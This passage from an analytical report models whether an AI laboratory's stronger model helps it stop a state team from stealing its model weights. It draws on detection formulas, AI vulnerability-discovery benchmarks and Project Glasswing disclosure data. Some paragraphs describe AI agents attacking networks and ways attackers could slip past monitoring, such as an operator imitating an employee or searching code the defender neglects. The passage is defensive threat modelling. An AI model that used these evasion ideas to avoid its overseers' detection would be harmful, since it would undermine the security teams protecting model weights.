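Detection often doesn't end a campaign, although the formula assumes it does. On the company network, the Opus defenders noticed the attacker after about two hours and never contained it. An alarm also does little if the security team is asleep or has hundreds of others to check. If the defender acts in time on only a share r of detections, the chance of success becomes p / (p + rd).

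| Share of detections acted on in time | Weaker model (p = 2%, d = 10%) | Stronger model (p = 5%, d = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 33% |
| Half | 29% | 50% |
| One in five | 50% | 71% |

A laboratory that is slow to respond therefore helps a weaker attacker a great deal, though it helps a stronger one too. When the laboratory acts on one detection in five, the weaker model does better than the stronger one does against a fully alert laboratory.

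Working faster can help an attacker in the same way as a slow response from the defender. Wei and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's figures for 2024, when criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to others, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. In the trial with two organisations, the defending agents also took 48 minutes to respond: 32 to detect the attacker and 16 to contain it. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gave a rate of more than 1,500 commands an hour for ARTEX. At that rate, an agent could run more than 1,200 commands in 48 minutes, compared with about 32 by hand.

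Defenders can automate their responses too. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defensive system with two tiers. One tier takes simple actions within a fixed time, while the other reasons more slowly about the situation. This system would probably catch a fast, noisy attacker before a quiet one.

Speed also helps attackers least at the end of a theft, when they copy out the weights. A strict limit on outgoing data can make the copying take more than a week, so a laboratory can respond slowly and still be in time. Without the limit, copying a one-terabyte file at 100 megabytes a second takes under three hours. The limit may therefore matter more than how fast the security team responds.

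The formula also wrongly treats every attempt as alike. In practice p rises as the operators learn the network, and d rises once an alarm has made the defenders suspicious. The attackers also don't know p in advance. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 4 per cent and an even chance that the laboratory has no flaw the model can exploit, which makes p zero. The average is still 2 per cent, but with d at 1 per cent the chance of success drops from 67 to 40 per cent. p is more likely to be zero with a weaker model, and in that case neither low detection nor patience helps.

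### Whether a stronger model catches more

A laboratory could use its stronger model to raise d. Since S depends on the ratio of p to d, a defender facing an attacker whose p is 5 per cent instead of 2 has to raise d from 10 to 25 per cent to keep S the same.

The only direct comparison is ambiguous. On the company network, the smaller model noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this ten times as fast, but by their figures it is six times. Yet the smaller model's defence achieved nothing. It changed no passwords, sent many of its agents to the wrong places, and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours. On the network with two organisations, it never detected the attack, and existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

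Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker there after 32 minutes. The stronger model gave the later warning on one network and the only warning on the other, but it responded better on both. In the formula, that looks like a higher r with no clear change in d. Even that is tentative, because each case was run only once and the researchers had written the instructions for Opus. Extra tokens don't seem to make up for a weaker model here, since doubling the token budget in Kassianik and colleagues' tests barely improved the investigation of a recorded break-in. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists better threat detection among the ways AI could help defenders, but this is a proposal rather than a measured gain.

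A better test would hold the attacker constant and change only the defender. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does this by testing trained software agents and five people experienced in reading security logs against the same automated attacker. Five people are too few to establish a detection rate, but a laboratory could run the same experiment on a copy of its own network with its newest model and an older one.

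The defender could also attack that copy with the open-weight models that a state team is likely to use, and adjust its alarms to what they do. Dawson and Wood similarly argue that monitoring should look for the careless habits that spoil an attack. Such monitoring would work best against a team that leaves its agents to run alone. An operator who logs in with a real employee's password and types a few commands a day looks much more like the employee than like any model, and no published test shows whether a stronger defending model can tell the operator from the employee.

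## What the laboratory gains from the stronger model

A laboratory doesn't have to catch an operator at work if it has already fixed the flaw the operator needs. The claim's fifth premise is that the laboratory can't stay ahead this way. But the laboratory also has experts, computing power and scaffolds, so the state's combination of model and resources has to beat the laboratory's.

The stronger model finds many more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. That was more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in version 148. The ratio is rough because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. What a state team can use depends on how much its finds overlap with the laboratory's.

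### A hundred flaws

Suppose the software protecting the model weights has 100 exploitable flaws. The laboratory finds and fixes 80 of them, and the attackers' weaker model finds 50. The attackers are left with no usable flaws if the laboratory fixed all 50, and with about ten, a fifth of the 50, if the two sets of discoveries are independent.

| Laboratory finds | Attackers find | Left if one set contains the other | Left if the sets are independent |
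|---|---|---|---|
| 80, with the stronger model | 50, with the weaker model | 0 | 10 |
| 50, with the weaker model | 50, with the weaker model | 0 | 25 |
| 80, with the stronger model | 80, with the stronger model | 0 | 16 |

In the independent case, the stronger model cuts the number of flaws left from 25 to ten. In the other case, the laboratory would be safe from the attackers' model whichever model it used.

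The state's experts may also find a few flaws by methods that no model uses, for example by studying stolen design documents. If they find three, the attackers have three flaws in the first case and 13 in the second. Suppose each remaining flaw has a one in ten chance of leading towards the weights. The chance that at least one does is then 27 per cent with three flaws, 65 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with 25.

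Real finds probably fall between the two cases, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. The laboratory could do worse than in the independent case if the state's team searches where it expects the laboratory not to look.

### How much the finds overlap

In 2017 two groups estimated how often a second person finds the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in a Harvard study of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. RAND compared secret exploits with public reports, while the Harvard group counted repeated reports of the same flaw, which may explain part of the difference. At these rates, if a state held 50 secret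 flaws, outsiders would find between three and ten of them in a year.

Those estimates describe people who mostly searched by hand. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI models the same 12 components from the core of the December 2025 version of Windows. Each model worked on each component once, with no source code and no hints, until it had written three million tokens. A flaw counted only if the model supplied a program that crashed Windows when the researchers ran it. They then ran the same programs on the September 2026 version to see which flaws Microsoft had not yet fixed.

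| Model | Weights | Flaws found | Still working in September | Serious flaws still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | 46 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | 23 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The finds that still worked in September total 110, but some were duplicates, leaving 70 different flaws. Only 16 of the 70 were found by more than one model. Those 16 account for 56 of the 110 finds, an average of 3.5 models per flaw. This suggests there is a small group of flaws that most capable models notice and a much larger group, each of which only one model happened to find. Sol found far more flaws than any other model but still missed 24 of the 70.

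The serious flaws, which could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, overlapped even less. The models' ten reports of serious flaws that still worked covered nine different flaws. So DeepSeek's small open-weight model, which cost $208 to run on all 12 components, found at least three serious flaws that Sol missed, unless the researchers rated two reports of the same flaw differently. Four flaws per model is a tiny sample, but it is direct evidence that a stronger model can miss flaws a weaker one finds.

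In September, 62 per cent of the three open-weight models' finds still worked, against 41 per cent for Sol, Opus 5 and Grok. This suggests that the weaker models did not find only easy flaws, since Microsoft should have fixed more of their finds if they had. Part of the difference may come from which software the models searched, because most of Sol's finds were in disk software that Microsoft was repairing heavily.

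Chance also plays a large part. For 77 of the 110 finds, another model had already looked at the faulty function and reported nothing. When the researchers ran one model, Sol, 11 times on the same components with various tools, 58 of the 125 unfixed flaws it found turned up in only one run.

Other studies found more overlap. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software on one company's working code, a gateway that passes requests to language models. They confirmed 265 flaws, about 38 of which were found by only one model. But even the best combination found only 60 per cent, counting both of its runs. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), six systems looked for 132 known flaws in the logic of business software. Together they found 63, of which 43 were found by at least two systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the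 open-weight GLM-5.2 shared 25 finds, more than any other pair.

These shares aren't directly comparable, because a flaw is more likely to turn up twice when 24 systems look for it than when seven do. How the researchers directed the search probably matters too. Galea Curmi and Wilde's scaffold picked out the same suspicious files for every model, while Kim and colleagues let each model choose what to read. If directing models to the same code makes them find the same flaws, a state team can reduce the overlap by building a scaffold that searches differently from the commercial ones.

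*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISLE, tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found. The best model found 65 of them in four passes, and all ten together found about 85. The researchers told the models which files to examine, which made the task much easier. The result suggests that weaker models can find many of the flaws that a defender's AI finds. It can't show how many flaws they would find that the defender missed, because the test included only flaws that AISLE's system had found.

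A laboratory can find more of the flaws that attackers would find by searching its own code with the open-weight models they are likely to use. This costs little. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 of AISLE's flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. But the attackers' next run will still differ from the laboratory's, even with the same model. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, an average run found between 68 and 91 per cent of what the same model found in two runs.

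### Thirteen firms with early access

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a trial of giving defenders a stronger model. Through it, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of them, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The paper counted the flaws publicly recorded in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026.

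The 13 firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had disclosed 29. The rise included serious flaws and flaws that no automatic test can confirm, as well as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The rise was only about 40 per cent relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

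The two estimates cover different periods. The comparison with the 26 firms stops in May, before Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, so it includes only two months of access. The 13 firms' lead over the Chinese firms, measured from February, was about 27 per cent in the first of those months and 68 per cent in the second. The two comparisons therefore roughly agree over the same period, and most of the 120 per cent came later.

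Anthropic chose the firms, which are among the largest software makers in the world, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. Mosk tested for this by moving the launch date back a year, and found no effect at the false date. When Mosk allowed the 13 firms their own rising trend, the estimate fell only to about 100 per cent.

His measure of growth has a more technical problem. He takes the logarithm of one plus the number of flaws, so that firms with none can stay in the sample. On this measure, a firm that doubles from 29 flaws to 58 grows by 97 per cent (59 ÷ 30), but one that doubles from one to two grows by only 50 per cent (3 ÷ 2). Large firms therefore appear to grow faster than small ones even when all are growing at the same rate. This matters here because the Chinese firms averaged less than one flaw a month. But a second method, which uses the counts themselves, gives an even bigger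 effect, with disclosures about three times as high, so the distortion doesn't explain the result.

Two other problems could bias these estimates in opposite directions. At the launch, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations, which may have included some of the 26 comparison firms. Oracle, one of the 26, more than doubled its monthly disclosures in April and May. If some of these firms had the model, 40 per cent is too low. But the 13 firms' own security teams account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures, or two fifths on a more generous count. Outside researchers, most of whom Anthropic had not given the model, roughly tripled their reports on the 13 firms' products. If better public AI tools drew them to famous American products more than to Chinese routers, 120 per cent overstates the effect of Mythos Preview.

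There is good evidence that early access helped defenders find more flaws, but much weaker evidence that it left attackers with fewer. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited fell only because the total grew, while the number exploited did not change. Nor did the number of zero-days that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them. The counts are so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change either way. He also notes that most of the zero-days attackers used in those months had probably been developed before the launch, so any benefit would appear later.

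The Windows tests give some idea of which flaws such a defender leaves unfixed. Microsoft had early access to Mythos Preview, and from June to September it disclosed nearly 600 flaws a month, six times its earlier average. Yet Kim and colleagues' open-weight models found flaws that worked against the September version of Windows. Microsoft may not have searched those components or may have had fixes waiting, and it may think some of the minor flaws are not worth fixing.

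### Slow repairs and other people's software

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose a laboratory's strong model needs an average of one month to find a particular flaw, and the attackers' weaker model needs five. If a is the attackers' monthly rate of discovery (0.2), d is the laboratory's (1) and r is the repair time in months, the chance that the attackers find the flaw before the repair is

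1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−ar)

The fraction is the chance that the laboratory finds the flaw first, and the last term is the chance that the attackers then fail to find it during the repair. The table compares this with a laboratory that has only the attackers' model, so d is also 0.2.

| Repair time | Stronger model | Attackers' model | Benefit of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50% | 33 points |
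| Two weeks | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Three months | 54% | 73% | 18 points |

A two-week repair removes little of the benefit, but a three-month one removes almost half. Both repair times are realistic. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic also follows the industry's convention that a finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner.

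Once a supplier publishes a repair, the flaw becomes easier to exploit, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. GLM-5.3 built exploits cheaply from Firefox repairs, so a state team with a weaker model can wait for defenders to find flaws with a stronger one, then attack whoever is slow to update. Mosk found that the number of the 13 firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as their disclosures did. A laboratory that takes a month to install updates therefore loses part of the benefit of its suppliers' better model.

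The laboratory can repair its own code as fast as its engineers can work, but much of the software it runs is maintained by other people, whose backlog of repairs can be long. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public register of flaws it has found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September.

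Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had passed 4,866 flaws on to software maintainers, and that they had fixed fewer than one in 20. Anthropic was also short of people to check what it found, and by October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 finds by hand. Maintainers also have to check the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw.

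VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and the register makes progress look slower than it is. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the register covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Mosk found that the 13 firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by an outside programme, and that Linux distributors still shipped half of their fixes within a day of publication. But Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and the 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months, though many more organisations than the 13 helped find them.

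A laboratory doesn't always have to wait for a fix, because it can change its own copy of an open-source program, though its engineers then have to maintain the altered version. With a closed product, such as an operating system or the software that controls a chip, it can find flaws but usually can't repair them. Neither the laboratory nor the attackers have the source code for these products, so they are on equal terms, and the laboratory's knowledge of its own systems helps only in deciding what to switch off.

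A state team has good reason to target suppliers that lack a strong model. Outside researchers who used to search the 13 firms' products appear to have shifted toward such suppliers. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on those products reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. Part of the fall may continue an earlier decline. The researchers' shift makes the other suppliers' software safer, but a state team that makes the same shift will keep the flaws it finds to itself.

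### People, buildings and the cost of covering everything

Better software does little to stop a bribed engineer or a tampered delivery. Suppose the stronger model cuts the attackers' chance of getting in through software from 40 to 10 per cent, and their chance through people and buildings stays at 20 per cent. Their overall chance falls from 52 to 28 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8). This removes three quarters of the software risk but less than half of the total. The attackers can also move staff and money from software to people and buildings, which would raise their 20 per cent chance there.

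Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, argued in 2025 that the cost of running AI could favour attackers, because they can concentrate their computation on one promising weakness while defenders have to pay to cover everything. This would considerably weaken the case against the fifth premise, because a laboratory with a better model could still lose by spreading its computation too thinly.

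In the Windows tests, Sol's search cost an average of $360 per component. At that rate, one pass over 10,000 similar components would cost a laboratory roughly $3.6 million, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford. But one pass is far from enough. Even all seven models together found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the tested components over the following nine months, and running each model once cost about $2,170 per component, or nearly $22 million for 10,000. DeepSeek's model cost $17 per component, so a state team could search a few hundred components many times over for very little money.

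The stronger model keeps finding more flaws when given more computation. In the last million tokens of each search, Sol found 43 flaws, up from 22 in the million before, while DeepSeek's model found two and Grok one. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were also still finding some. At these token budgets, software as complex as Windows still has many flaws left for the best models to find, so the two sides are not yet converging on the same complete list.

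Staff costs may limit the laboratory sooner than computing costs. Outside the three disk components where it found most of its flaws, Sol found about two per component. At that rate, a single pass over 10,000 components would give the laboratory's engineers around 19,000 flaws to check and repair or pass on to suppliers. An attacker can stop after finding one good flaw, but has to learn which components the laboratory uses, which the laboratory already knows.

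### Shrinking the target

The reply to Withers is that a laboratory chooses how much it has to defend. It can keep the weights on a few machines that run very little software and are cut off from most of the company. Three of the 12 Windows components accounted for three quarters of the flaws that the seven models found, and all three read disks and disk images. A machine that stores weights doesn't need to open disk images from outside, so a laboratory could remove or block that software without knowing of any flaws in it.

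A smaller target also lets the laboratory make better use of its stronger model. Fifty passes of Sol over 20 components would cost about $360,000, and the engineers could examine every result. Because different runs find different flaws, searching a small system repeatedly should uncover a much larger share of the flaws the attackers find than a single pass over a large one.

If the laboratory shrinks the software in the earlier example until it has ten flaws instead of 100, and both sides find the same shares of them, the independent case leaves one flaw instead of ten. If each flaw has a one in ten chance of leading to the weights, the attackers' chance of reaching them falls from 65 to 10 per cent. The laboratory would get much of this gain with a weaker model too, because shrinking the software would reduce the remaining flaws from 25 to two or three.

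The laboratory can cut the software around its weights only so far. A model that serves customers has to run on many machines, with chip software from outside suppliers and a connection for requests and answers, and researchers need to work with the weights too. If only a few programs separate the state's experts from the weights, the experts will spend their years on those programs, so the number of flaws that only they can find may fall by much less than the total.
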